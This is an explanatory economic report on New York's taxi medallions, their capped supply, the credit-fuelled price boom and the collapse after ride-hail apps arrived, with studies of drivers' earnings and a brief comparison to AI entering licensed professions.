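# Taxi medallions, ride-hail and AI: what one fight over displaced work predicts for professional jobs

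## Taxi licences, ride-hail apps and the parties to the fight

A taxi medallion is a transferable permit, limited in number, to operate one taxi in a US city. Elsewhere it is called a taxi licence, plate or permit. Boston, Chicago and New York began capping taxis in the 1930s. The cities then grew while the number of medallions hardly did, and medallions became expensive, eventually costing more than $1 million in New York. In the early 2010s, ride-hail companies such as Uber and Lyft, which match passengers with drivers through a smartphone app, began carrying the same passengers without medallions. *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022), a law-school note on the debts that followed, puts the price of a New York medallion at about $160,000 by 2018. Drivers, owners, lenders, platforms and governments fought over who should bear the loss.

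### What a medallion permits

A medallion is a small metal plate on a taxi's hood. It gives the taxi the right to pick up street-hail passengers anywhere in the city, according to Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities*, a study of medallion prices in New York and Chicago. In New York, no other vehicle could lawfully pick up street hails until the city created "green cabs" for its outer districts in the 2010s. The city's taxi rules define a street hail as a shout, whistle, raised arm or similar signal from a person ready to travel at once.

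A car needs no medallion to carry passengers who book in advance, because such a ride is not a street hail. Neighbourhood car services, and the "black cars" that mostly served corporate accounts, relied on these bookings. In the 1990s, Schaller and Gilbert pointed out in *Villain or Bogeyman?* that nobody limited the number of these vehicles, despite talk of a taxi monopoly.

The permit's owner does not have to drive the taxi. *Taxicab Medallions* (Barlett and Yilmaz, 2011), a comparison of several cities for the District of Columbia's government, reports that New York had about 44,000 certified taxi drivers and 13,200 medallions. Most drivers therefore worked on a medallion that somebody else owned. Until 2017 the city separated medallions into two classes. An individual could own one independent medallion, and for many years had to drive the taxi for a minimum number of shifts. Companies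 held corporate medallions in groups of two or more and rented out the cabs.

### Why cities capped the number of taxis

Boston capped taxi licences in 1930, Chicago in 1934 and New York in 1937. The number of cabs in New York had peaked at 21,000 in 1931, as the Depression cut demand and pushed unemployed workers into driving. Unlicensed "wildcat" drivers undercut licensed drivers' fares, and in 1934 many drivers went on strike. The city's Board of Aldermen passed the Haas Act in 1937, citing congested streets, long hours and poor pay. Existing holders could renew their licences each year, but the city stopped issuing new ones, which capped the number at 13,595. Some owners let their licences lapse when they left the trade, and by the 1940s the number had fallen to 11,787, where it stayed until 1996.

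Drivers' pay was at stake, but so were the interests of transport companies. Barlett and Yilmaz record that the large taxi companies wanted fewer part-time drivers and higher fares, and that streetcar and bus operators wanted fewer taxis to compete with. The two accounts are compatible, since drivers were badly off in 1934 and the fleets also stood to gain from the remedy.

The Haas Act also let owners transfer their licences if the city approved the buyer. A city can cap licences without allowing this. From 1978 San Francisco treated medallions as city property, forbade their sale and gave them only to working drivers, who could wait 15 years or longer for one. Drivers in New York needed a large sum of money to buy one.

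### How an app works around the cap

New York's licensing scheme depended on the difference between hailing a car and booking one. By 1987 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) had made medallion owners remove the dispatch radios from their taxis, so taxis were limited to street hails and bookings went to other cars. Before smartphones, taxis and booked cars rarely competed for a person standing at the kerb.

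For a passenger, booking a car through an app is much like hailing one on the street, since the car arrives within minutes. In law it is a prearranged trip, because the platform sends the request to a nearby driver, who accepts it before meeting the passenger. The TLC therefore licensed the app companies as black-car businesses, a class open to firms that dispatched booked trips and took more than 90 per cent of their payments in some form other than cash. Black cars had no limit on their numbers, while yellow and green cabs did, according to the mayor's office in the *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (City of New York, 2016). The Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel of council members, drivers, owners, lenders and academics, reported that by March 2018 the city had about 130,000 licensed for-hire vehicles and was adding some 2,000 a month.

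Medallion owners and lenders argued in court that there was no longer a material difference between booking a car through an app and hailing one on the street. A federal appeals court rejected their case, holding that taxis and for-hire vehicles were not similarly situated and that the city had a rational basis for regulating them differently, according to Justia's summary of *Progressive Credit Union v. City of New York* (2018).

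In New York, the apps avoided only the cap on vehicles. Their drivers still needed a commercial licence, a background check and a city inspection of the car. In San Francisco and Washington, the apps also avoided the licensing of drivers. People without a commercial licence could carry passengers in their own cars, and the platform was responsible for checking them.

### Who stood to lose or gain

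Owner-drivers had both a job and an asset, the medallion, which they had usually borrowed money to buy. Fleet owners held many medallions and lived on the fees drivers paid to lease them. They needed drivers as much as passengers, and the apps competed with them for both.

Lease drivers, who own no medallion and rent a taxi by the shift or week, were the larger group. In 2005 only 29 per cent of New York's taxis were owner-driven. Schaller and Gilbert give figures for a typical fleet driver in early 1987, who took in $137.85 a shift, paid $60 for the cab and $13.50 for fuel, and kept $64.35. Since the fee was flat, the driver alone bore any fall in takings. With the same costs, a tenth less revenue would have cut the driver's pay by more than a fifth. But a lease driver owned nothing that a platform could devalue, and the apps offered a way out of the lease. "Uber is my friend; they are weakening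 taxi companies," an Arlington driver said in The Nation's *Uber and the Taxi Industry’s Last Stand*, a former cabdriver's account of the fight in Virginia.

Lenders considered medallion loans fairly safe because they could repossess and sell the medallion if a driver stopped paying. That protection depended on medallions keeping their price. One credit union held over 1,400 medallions as collateral for more than $700 million in loans, or roughly half a million dollars each, according to a court summary, New York Appellate Digest's *Credit Union Which Holds Security Interests in Over 1400 Taxicab Medallions* (2018). Several lenders specialising in medallion loans later became insolvent.

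The city government regulated taxis, collected taxes from them and sold the medallions. Its auctions raised about $85 million in 1996 and 1997 and another $359 million between November 2013 and March 2014, so a policy that lowered medallion prices also lowered the city's future revenue. App trips brought in sales tax but not the 50-cent surcharge that every taxi passenger paid towards public transport.

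The platforms took a commission on each fare, around 20 per cent in Uber's case when The Nation's article appeared, and gained from each additional driver. Investors' money let them run at a loss while they attracted customers. Anyone with the right licence could become an app driver and find passengers through a platform, but no cap on driver numbers protected app drivers' earnings.

Riders gained shorter waits and easier payment, according to the city's 2015 survey, though 44 per cent thought it unfair that Uber raised prices at busy times. Yellow cabs had never served the whole city well, and in 2014, 90 per cent of their trips started in Manhattan. But passengers who paid cash or used a wheelchair depended on taxis, and the mayor's office expected the accessible share of the city's for-hire fleet to shrink as the apps grew.

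### Three kinds of loss

"Displacement" commonly runs together three losses that can fall on different people:

- Job loss: a person who wants to go on working in the occupation can no longer find work in it.
- Earnings loss: the person stays in the occupation and takes home less for the same hours.
- Asset loss: something the person owns, whose price depended on the occupation, falls in price.

Counting workers measures only job loss. Lost pay shows up in hourly earnings, and lost licence value shows up in sale prices. Either measure can collapse while the number of workers stays the same.

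Adding an owner-driver's full loss of earnings to the full fall in the medallion's price counts part of the loss twice. Bagchi treats the medallion as a financial asset whose price should equal the present value of the profits people expect from it. When fares fall, the owner-driver earns less each year, and the medallion's price falls because people expect those lower earnings to continue.

Splitting the income avoids this. Let *R* be what a cab brings in each week after the costs of the car, and *L* the weekly rent of a medallion. *L* is the return on the asset, and *R* − *L* is pay for driving. A lasting fall in *L* lowers the medallion's price, and only a fall in *R* − *L* should be counted as lost earnings. In Schaller and Gilbert's figures for 1987, a cab shared by two drivers had $1,088 left each week after car and fuel costs. The medallion's owner took $375 and the drivers split the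 other $713. An owner-driver received both kinds of income and might never have had reason to separate them.

A lease driver who chose to hand back the cab and sign up with Uber lost no asset, since the driver owned no medallion. The move was also not job loss on any useful definition of the occupation, because the driver still carried passengers for hire on the same streets. Counting only those who drive yellow cabs would make such moves look like lost jobs. The number of active yellow-cab drivers in New York fell by five per cent in about two years, and over 1,200 drivers moved to the apps in the first half of 2015.

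It is less clear whether app work paid better. In the city's survey of licensed drivers in September 2015, a slight majority of app drivers believed that it paid better than the rest of the trade, a third thought it paid about the same, and 11 per cent thought it paid worse. Only 27 per cent of those who had switched gave income as their main reason. These are drivers' opinions from a time when platforms were recruiting with bonuses and earnings guarantees. They show that switching was often attractive in 2015, but not what the same drivers earned once the offers ended.

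A driver who owned a cab could lose more by the same move. An article in The Nation reports that drivers in Arlington, Virginia, had paid $30,000 to $50,000 for cabs on a grey market, and that the cabs lost all of that value before some of the drivers left for Uber.

The owner-driver who keeps driving in debt is nearly the opposite case. Jacobs describes Alix, a Haitian immigrant who bought a New York medallion in 2006 for $385,000, all of it borrowed. As the medallion's price rose, his lender let him borrow more, and he paid for a new car and his daughter's wedding. Then Uber's drivers arrived and his fares fell. By 2016 medallions were selling for $160,000, and Alix was working longer hours and cutting his spending to meet the monthly loan payment.

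An employment survey would have counted Alix as employed throughout, but his earnings fell and he lost $225,000 on his medallion relative to what he paid for it. The loss would be several times larger if measured from the 2014 peak, but he never sold at that price. He did borrow against part of the paper gain and spend the money, which he still owed after the gain had disappeared.

Alix's debt kept him driving, because he could never have repaid it without that income. He stopped in March 2020, aged over 70, because of the pandemic. Asset loss can in this way keep people in an occupation that is getting worse, and a headcount will then understate the damage. The debt is not a fourth kind of loss, because an owner with no loan lost just as much on the medallion.

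### Timeline

- 1937: New York's Board of Aldermen passed the Haas Act and capped the city's taxis.
- 1971: City lawmakers created the TLC.
- 1979: The TLC allowed fleets to lease cabs by the day, which moved fuel costs and the risk of a slow shift on to drivers.
- 1996: The city held its first medallion auction.
- 2011: Uber began operating in New York in May. Jacobs dates the TLC's official permission to 2013.
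- 2014: In March the city auctioned medallions for as much as $1.2 million each, shortly before the price fell.
- 2015: The TLC issued rules for hailing by app in January, and in September a court in Queens ruled that for-hire vehicles could take such hails.
- 2018: The city council paused new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, ending the apps' unlimited growth.
- 2021: In November the city brokered an agreement to reduce many medallion owners' debts.
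- 2026: New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis, taxis that an AI system drives with no human driver, after taxi drivers, app drivers and unions opposed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Massachusetts dropped a similar measure under pressure from a union of app drivers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

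### Why the episode invites comparison with AI

Like the taxi trade, law and medicine reserve tasks for licence holders, who have paid heavily to get in. AI can now do some of those tasks without a licence, much as the apps served people at the kerb without a medallion. Unlike medallion owners, professionals cannot sell their licences, so a lawyer's asset loss would have to take another form, such as a degree that no longer repays its cost. Robotaxis are a closer test, because there AI threatens the same occupation again. The taxi case suggests three predictions, any of which could turn out wrong. First, incumbents whose interests normally conflict, as those of fleet owners and lease drivers did, will form a coalition against the newcomer, and the newcomer's own workers will join it once automation reaches their jobs. Second, governments will compensate incumbents late and in part, and more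 readily for lost assets than for lost earnings. Third, professions will use their influence over licensing bodies to keep AI out of reserved work, and will defend this as protection of the public.

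## Why a taxi licence had a price, and why the price collapsed

A New York taxi permit cost $10 in 1937, according to Jacobs. In 2013 one sold for $1.32 million, the highest price in Bagchi's data, though it still gave much the same right. The price rose because the cap on permits made each one a claim on future income, and buyers bid for that income.

### Scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is income that exists only because the law limits how many people may supply a service. Without a cap on cabs, new ones would enter the trade until a cab's takings only just covered the car, the fuel and a driver's pay. A cap keeps those new cabs out, so takings can stay above these costs, and the difference goes to whoever holds the permit.

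A driver earns a wage for hours at the wheel and a return on skill for knowing, for example, when the airport queue is worth joining. The driver can take that knowledge to another cab or to an app. The rent comes from owning the permit, so a fleet owner who never drives still collects it. If the city gave a permit to everyone who asked, drivers would keep their wages and their returns on skill, but the rent would disappear.

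Credentials are a harder case because they can be valuable both for the skill they show and for their scarcity. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, the economist Tullock (1986) described the first students at South Carolina's state university. They learned Latin and Greek, which had little commercial value, but they gained anyway because so few people in the state had a degree. The gain disappeared as more students enrolled. A lawyer's income may also reflect both skill and scarcity, but a lawyer's licence can't be sold as a medallion could, so there is no sale price to show how much of that income is rent.

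### How a yearly rent becomes a price

Let *R* be the owner's yearly net income from leasing out a medallion (*L* above was the weekly figure). Let *r* be the yearly return investors require, *g* the yearly growth rate of *R*, and *h* the chance in any year that the privilege ends and the medallion becomes worthless.

An investor who pays *P* wants *rP* a year. The medallion brings in *R*, plus *gP* in appreciation if its price grows in step with the rent. Against that stands an expected loss of *hP*, because the investor loses the whole price with probability *h*. At a fair price the two sides balance:

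*rP* = *R* + *gP* − *hP*

*P* = *R* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

The formula equals the sum of all future rents, each discounted for delay and for the chance that the privilege has ended by then. It works only if *r* + *h* is greater than *g*, since otherwise the sum is infinite.

A hypothetical medallion with *R* = $50,000, *r* = 8 per cent, *g* = 3 per cent and *h* = 0 has a price of $50,000 / 0.05, or $1,000,000. An app company then opens in the city, and investors start to believe that the privilege has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year (*h* = 10 per cent). The price drops to $50,000 / 0.15, about $333,000, even though cabs are still earning as much as before. If *R* later falls by 30 per cent, to $35,000, the price falls again to about $233,000.

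The fall in *R* looks minor only because it came second. Had *R* fallen first, the price would have gone from $1,000,000 to $700,000, and the rise in *h* would then have removed another $467,000. How many dollars of a crash each cause explains depends on the order in which we count them.

The driver of that cab may not have noticed the first blow. Even when takings fall, the owner can bear most of the loss, because the owner gets what is left after paying the driver enough to stay. In Schaller and Gilbert's 1987 figures, a cab left $375 a week for its owner and $713 for its two drivers. If a fifth of that total disappeared, $870 would remain. If the drivers could earn their $713 with a competitor, the owner would have to accept $157, a cut of 58 per cent, to keep them. The licence's value can therefore collapse while drivers' income barely changes, although the drivers bear the loss until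 the owner lowers the lease fee.

New York fits this only in part. Jacobs reports that drivers' average yearly earnings fell by $10,000 between 2013 and 2016, a serious loss but small compared with the $343,000 that the average independent medallion lost in value over the same years. After that, pay and medallion prices moved in opposite directions. The TLC (2026) said in budget testimony that the median full-time yellow-cab driver grosses about $60 an hour, up from $50 in 2019. Medallions lost nearly a third of their price between late 2019 and late 2025. Inflation has probably absorbed the rise in pay. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that the average yellow-cab driver takes home only $40,000 to $58,000 a year after expenses and before tax.

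### The transitional gains trap

Many government programmes seem designed to help an industry, yet the people in it do no better than anyone else. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, offered an explanation, which runs as follows for taxis:

1. The city caps permits and lets the existing operators keep theirs. They begin to earn a rent.
2. Permits trade, and their price rises until it equals the value of the rents that buyers expect.
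3. The first holders sell and leave with the gain.
4. Their successors have paid full price, so they earn ordinary pay and an ordinary return on their money.
5. Riders keep paying for the cap through higher fares or longer waits, although nobody now in the trade is doing unusually well.
6. Abolishing the cap would destroy what the successors paid for. They fight abolition, and the cap stays.

The invented medallion illustrates the fourth step. Its buyer pays $1,000,000 and receives $50,000 in rent and $30,000 in appreciation, the same 8 per cent the money would have earned elsewhere. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) likewise describes owners who earn only a normal return under an inefficient policy. According to a working paper from the FTC, the US competition regulator, the windfall went to "the initial generation of owners", a view the paper calls popular among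 economists.

The blog post *No transitional gains traps?* (2012) concedes the economist Don Wittman's point that the trap is "a bit of a puzzle". If a cap costs riders more than it earns the holders, a city should be able to buy the holders out and make everyone better off. One obstacle is that buying New York's 13,587 medallions at $1 million each would have cost more than $13 billion, while each rider had only a small sum at stake.

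Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that New York could not deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out owner-drivers' savings. He thought phasing out the cap was no better, since few people would buy an asset certain to depreciate. The invented figures support him, because announcing that the cap will end in ten years immediately cuts the price of a licence from $1,000,000 to below $400,000. Dublin eased the problem by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

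Within about ten years, the apps had undone much of the cap's effect in New York without its repeal, although Kay called the harm from such schemes irreversible. The trap explains why governments seldom abolish such a privilege, but it doesn't stop a competitor from making the permit unnecessary. A buyer who concluded that *h* was close to zero because abolition was politically difficult had overlooked the risk from competitors.

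Medallion buyers had reason to expect that the rules might change. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, observes that legal change is common and that virtually all reform creates gains and losses for people who acted under the old rules. A buyer who sees the risk pays less. With *h* at 10 per cent, the invented medallion costs $333,000 and brings in 15 per cent of its price in rent each year, compared with 5 per cent at $1,000,000. The extra income compensates the owner for the risk, so one who has collected it for years has a weak complaint when the privilege ends. Tullock argued that a similar premium would arise if Alaska paid residents cash from its oil revenue but might stop. He expected newcomers to discount the payments, leaving existing residents with a lasting gain roughly equal to the risk premium plus the cost of moving.

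The objection is strong against buyers who paid a discounted price, but much weaker against those who bought at the peak. Prices near $1 million seem to have included little allowance for risk, and the city did nothing to suggest that they should. Its pamphlet for a 2014 auction showed a graph of medallion prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to infonews.ca's *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*.

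### New York's prices from the 1940s to 2026

The price of a medallion had reached $100,000 by 1985 and rose fastest after 2001. By 2014 federal officials were worried about a 455 per cent increase since 2001, which implies a starting price of somewhat under $200,000. The state attorney general put the 2004 price at $283,300, according to The Hill's *New York attorney general threatens to sue NYC over alleged taxi fraud*.

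The average medallion price bottomed out at $79,106 in May 2021, during the pandemic, according to *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* by Matthew Daus, who chaired the TLC in the 2000s. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, in the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025), reported a recovery from $90,000 to $115,000 over the year to October 2025. A year later, medallions sold for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

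| Date | Price | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s | $2,500 | Average | Taxi Medallion Task Force |
| September 1997 | $233,210 | Top auction bid, independent | Taxi Medallion Task Force |
| 2004 | $283,300 | Attorney general's figure | The Hill |
| 2009 | $571,602 | Average, independent | Bagchi |
| 2012 | $713,368 | Average, independent | Bagchi |
| 2014 | $948,186 | Average, independent | Bagchi |
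| 2016 | $556,729 | Average, independent | Bagchi |
| January 2018 | $188,796 | Average | Taxi Medallion Task Force |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Average | Taxi Medallion Task Force |
| May 2021 | $79,106 | Average | Daus |
| May 2022 | $137,330 | Average | Daus |
| October 2025 | $115,000 | Market price | AutoMarketplace |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 | City records | Nessen and Khalifeh |

The rows mix different kinds of figures, so small differences between them mean little. Corporate medallions cost about $200,000 more than independent ones on average. Jacobs, in the story of the driver Alix, gives a price of $160,000 for 2016, but this does not match the sales records for that year and is probably from 2018.

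AutoMarketplace reports that Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, has told investors that medallions gained roughly 10 per cent a year for 66 years and then lost more than 80 per cent. He offered this as an analogy for what AI could do to many companies. A buyer could not safely have used that 10 per cent as *g*, because with *r* at 8 per cent the formula gives no finite price. A price can rise faster than the rent for a time if buyers accept a lower return or expect faster growth, but they can change their minds about both.

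The cap now matters less than it did. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that 2,971 medallions, more than a fifth of the total, were in storage in December 2025. A stored medallion earns no rent, but the others still seem to earn some. Drivers' weekly lease payments have risen by 32 per cent since 2022, about twice as fast as the trade's operating costs, according to city figures that Khalifeh reports. The price of a stored medallion presumably reflects the chance of further recovery.

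### The city as seller

The city gained from high medallion prices because it sold new medallions and took a 5 per cent tax on private resales, as Thorbecke (2020) reported. Between 1996 and 2014 the TLC held 21 auctions and sold 1,850 medallions. The top bid for an independent medallion rose from $177,000 in May 1996 to $360,000 in 2004, $524,000 in 2008 and $965,000 in the last round. The attorney general claimed that auctions and transfer taxes brought in more than $855 million between 2002 and 2014 (Courthouse News, *AG Demands $810M for Inflating NYC Taxi Medallions*).

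In Tullock's account, the first holder takes the gain. At these auctions the city was the first holder, and winning bidders paid up front for the whole expected rent. Jacobs writes that the city advertised a medallion as a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" for its sales in the mid-2000s, and the TLC stopped reviewing how buyers had raised the money.

It suspended further auctions in 2015 as prices dropped. In March 2016 the TLC's commissioner, Meera Joshi, told the city council that the resale market was essentially "frozen".

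### Loans that nobody expected borrowers to repay

Many buyers borrowed from credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. The law normally limits a credit union's business lending, but several medallion lenders qualified for exceptions. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), also exempted medallion loans from a rule that required a 20 per cent down payment.

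The Taxi Medallion Task Force examined about 400 loans from court cases. A typical loan ran for three or four years at 3 to 4 per cent interest, but its monthly payments were set as if it would be repaid over 25 to 30 years. Most of the principal therefore fell due at the end in a single "balloon" payment. A borrower who owed $600,000 at 4 per cent on a 30-year schedule would pay about $2,860 a month and still owe about $555,000 after four years. Lender and borrower would then refinance with another short loan and a fresh 30-year schedule, which delayed full repayment further. Some loans required only interest, $2,000 a month in this example, so the principal never shrank.

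Terms like these could by themselves raise the price of a medallion. A buyer who needs no savings and pays only interest can keep bidding until the interest equals the rent. At 4 per cent, $50,000 a year covers the interest on $1.25 million, with nothing set aside for risk. The NCUA's inspector general reviewed three failed credit unions and found that they had often based loans on "inflated market values" and frequently failed to analyse borrowers' finances fully. Each high sale could then support a larger loan to the next buyer. According to Jacobs, NCUA inspectors were routinely finding violations by 2012 but chose not to penalise the lenders.

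A city review in July 2019 found that brokers, who arranged medallion purchases and loans, often broke the rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, did not explain loan terms adequately and failed to use written agreements.

In February 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, made the most serious accusation, which was against the city itself. She demanded $810 million over what she called a 14-year fraud. In a notice of claim, she alleged that the city had known by 2011 that medallion prices had "outstripped" their underlying value, but kept selling medallions. James also accused the city of allowing collusive bidding and hiding an internal analysis, Newsday reported. The mayor's press secretary called the investigation frivolous and blamed the "carelessness and greed of others". A notice of claim is a step towards a lawsuit, so James's allegations carry less weight than the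 findings on lenders and brokers.

### A credit bubble or competition?

One explanation is that easy loans and official promotion had pushed medallion prices higher than rents could support, so prices would have crashed even without Uber. The other is that medallions were worth roughly what people paid for them until the apps took passengers away from taxis. Daus, who had run the TLC through several auctions and so had reason to prefer the second explanation, called the crisis "primarily the result of Uber's exponential growth", according to Windels Marx's *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!* (2020). The Task Force blamed both causes and made no finding on whether medallions had been overvalued at their peak.

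The timing supports competition from ride-hail as an explanation for the collapse. Uber's trips in New York rose from 2 million in the second quarter of 2014 to 8 million a year later, while yellow-cab trips fell from 42 million to 38 million. In the last quarter of 2014 the median corporate medallion dropped from $1.2 million to $950,000. By September 2019 the average taxi took $225 a day in fares, 52 per cent less than six years earlier, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force.

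Bagchi tried to measure the connection between Uber's growth and medallion prices. Ridership figures were missing for most of the period, so he compared monthly medallion prices with the volume of Google searches for "Uber", allowing for taxi revenue, interest rates and drivers' wages. The rise in searches between 2013 and 2016 was associated with a fall of about $275,000 in the price of independent medallions and $400,000 in the price of corporate ones, roughly four-fifths of the actual fall in each case. These are correlations between measures that were trending for many reasons, and Bagchi doubts that anyone could isolate the effect of a single development.

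The evidence for a bubble comes from the years before the fall. The price of independent medallions kept rising until 2013, two years after Uber arrived, and did not start to drop until mid-2014. At the peak they sold for 5.5 times a cab's yearly revenue, and corporate medallions for 6.7 times, while the median large American company traded at 2.2 times its sales in 2016. Bagchi is wary of that comparison because the law had shielded taxis from competition. Others besides medallion owners also misjudged Uber. In June 2014 a well-known commentator valued it at $5.9 billion, just after investors had valued it at $17 billion, and within two years investors valued it at $66 billion.

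Comparing Chicago with New York helps to separate the explanations. Chicago capped its medallions at 6,904, and their average price rose from $78,140 in 2007 to $350,962 in 2013, then fell 82 per cent to $61,717 in 2016. New York's independent medallions had lost 41 per cent by then, even though taxi revenue had fallen further from its peak there than in Chicago. New York's auctions and advertising cannot explain Chicago's crash. Nor can falling income explain why the price fell further where income held up better, and the interest rate on Chicago's medallion loans was falling, so higher rates were not the cause. The remaining explanation is expectations, the *h* and *g* of the formula. An early sign came in September 2013, when Chicago offered 50 new medallions at a minimum of $360,000 and found no buyers.

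Bagchi suggests two reasons for the gap between the cities. Street hailing works well in crowded Manhattan, so the exclusive right to it kept some value there. New York also required fingerprinting, drug tests and a course for app drivers, while Chicago required none of these. Later prices weaken the first reason. By November 2019 New York's average price was 83 per cent below the 2014 average for independent medallions, so dense streets seem to have delayed the fall but not reduced it.

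The Chicago evidence does not show that the lenders were blameless, however. Prices there had more than quadrupled in six years, and Medallion Financial, a large specialist lender, had 88 per cent of its medallion loans in the two cities. The Chicago data are also thin, with 30 sales in 2016 compared with 507 in 2012. Bagchi's method attributes a drop of about $320,000 in Chicago to Uber, which is more than prices actually fell and a reason not to take such estimates literally.

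Once prices began to fall, the two causes made each other worse. Owners found loans harder to repay because takings were down, and they could not refinance because their medallions were worth less. Banks then stopped lending for medallions, leaving only cash buyers, as an industry veteran explained in a news report circulated in early 2018 by UTRC, a transport research centre. In 2019, 66 per cent of medallion transfers were foreclosures.

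The 2004 price of $283,300 gives a rough way to weigh the two causes, because it came before the steepest part of the boom and seven years before Uber. By November 2019 the average price was 42 per cent below that, so even a buyer who had avoided the boom would have lost heavily, and competition is the likelier cause of that loss. But about 85 per cent of the fall since 2014 reversed gains made since 2004. Some of those gains were probably justified, since the TLC raised fares in 2012, but the rest depended on loans that borrowers could keep up payments on only while prices kept rising.

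## Who bore the losses

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ultimately bears a cost, who may not be the person who first pays it. Suppose a passenger in 2014 takes an Uber instead of a yellow cab. The lease driver loses the fare first, because the fee for the cab is flat. If enough lease drivers quit, the fleet owner has to lower the fee, which shifts the loss to the owner. The lower fee reduces the medallion's value, and if the owner then defaults, the lender bears part of the loss. If the lender fails, an insurance fund pays its depositors. But drivers with no other work cannot force the fee down, so the loss can stay with them, and a lender who holds a personal guarantee can shift the loss back to the borrower by going after the borrower's home.

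### Drivers' jobs and pay

*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on drivers, using US tax records from 2010 to 2016. The figures here are from the November 2025 version. The study followed people who had reported income as self-employed taxi or limousine drivers in both 2009 and 2010, before the apps spread. For each later year, it recorded whether these incumbents were still driving and what they earned after expenses. Most drivers were self-employed in 2010, when the industry had about 163,000 self-employed drivers and 42,000 on wages.

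The study counted drivers as leaving only if they gave up self-employed driving altogether. Those who switched from a taxi to Uber still counted as drivers, because the tax data put both in the same industry.

Uber had entered two metropolitan areas by mid-2011, nine by mid-2012 and 70 by mid-2014, so the economists could compare drivers in areas where it had operated for years with drivers in areas it had not yet reached. Their models control for lasting differences between areas, recent local job growth, the general trend, and each driver's age, sex, ethnicity and education. The economists also estimate separate effects for areas whose main city capped the number of taxis (31 of the 103 larger areas) and for New York, where app drivers needed a TLC licence.

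The study splits incumbents at $12,000 of net earnings from driving in 2010, which divides them roughly in half. The threshold is low because most of a driver's revenue goes to expenses. In 2011 the average incumbent took in $40,180 and reported $12,290 after expenses.

Four years after Uber's arrival, compared with what would otherwise have happened, the estimated effects in 2015 dollars were:

| Outcome | No cap on taxis | Cap, outside New York | New York |
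|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of leaving, low earners | +6.6 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Yearly chance of leaving, high earners | −0.3 points | −0.5 points | −1.2 points |
| Yearly earnings, low earners | −$636 | +$6 | +$915 |
| Yearly earnings, high earners | −$1,195 | −$412 | +$919 |

Only low earners became more likely to leave. About 16 per cent of them left in an average year anyway, so the 6.6-point rise increased their chance of leaving by around two-fifths. The changes for high earners, and for low earners in New York, are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Driving may have been a sideline for many low earners, but most of those whom Uber pushed out do not seem to have found other work. Low earners' chance of leaving all recorded employment rose by about 5 points.

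Among those who kept driving, the clear losses were in areas without a cap, where high earners made almost 7 per cent less than they otherwise would have. The two estimates for capped areas outside New York are too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

The revision did not change the main result. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a summary of the earlier version, gave the same losses in round figures, $1,200 and $600 a year. The summary reported that few of those who left the industry took other jobs, while the revised paper finds a somewhat smaller effect on leaving all work than on leaving the industry. The revised paper also includes an estimate of how far incumbents drove, which the summary does not.

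That estimate divides each driver's reported expenses by the tax authority's standard rate per mile. It implies that four years after Uber arrived, incumbents in uncapped areas were driving about 80 more miles a week, which would mean they kept most of their income by working harder. The measure is crude because expenses include fees to the taxi company or platform, so a driver who moved to Uber and paid different fees could appear to have changed mileage without doing so.

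Few areas had had Uber for four years, so the four-year figures rest partly on an assumption that its effect grew by the same amount each year. Models without that assumption gave almost the same earnings losses outside New York, but smaller rises in exits. The losses in uncapped areas also describe only a small part of the trade. Judging by the averages printed beside the results, those areas accounted for about 13 per cent of incumbents' exposure to Uber, counted in driver-years, while New York accounted for 62 per cent.

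#### Why a cap went with smaller losses

New drivers entered slightly faster in areas where a cap had kept competitors out than in uncapped areas, but the difference is not statistically significant. Uber could have hurt drivers most in capped areas by letting those competitors in, but Abraham and colleagues had allowed for the opposite result. A capped city may have many passengers whom taxis never served, and an app that reaches them adds trips as well as drivers.

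Scarcity rent may be another reason. Where permits were capped, their owners could give up some of this rent before drivers' pay had to fall. Without a cap, there was no such rent to absorb losses. The study tests neither explanation.

New York's gains surprised the economists. The city's stricter rules for app drivers may have protected drivers who already held the licence. The industry also includes drivers of limousines and booked cars, who gained a new source of passengers in Uber. Jacobs, by contrast, reports a $10,000 fall in New York drivers' average earnings. If that average covers only people still driving taxis, it leaves out anyone who did better by switching to an app, whereas the tax study includes them. Neither figure is a good guide to what happened to owner-drivers who could not switch.

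### The earlier estimate of a 10 per cent fall

Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, had already found that incumbent drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those in areas without Uber, with no significant change in the total hours drivers worked. They too used Uber's arrival in different areas at different times, and they checked their results by comparing taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect. But their data came from the American Community Survey, which questions a fresh sample of one in a hundred US residents each year, so they could not follow individual drivers over time.

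Their working paper, *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), gives more detail on these results, covering the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. Hourly earnings fell by up to 10 per cent among drivers on wages and rose by a similar percentage among the self-employed, but the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Total hours rose by about 8 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 6 per cent to a rise of more than 20 per cent. The finding of "no significant fall" is therefore compatible with a moderate fall.

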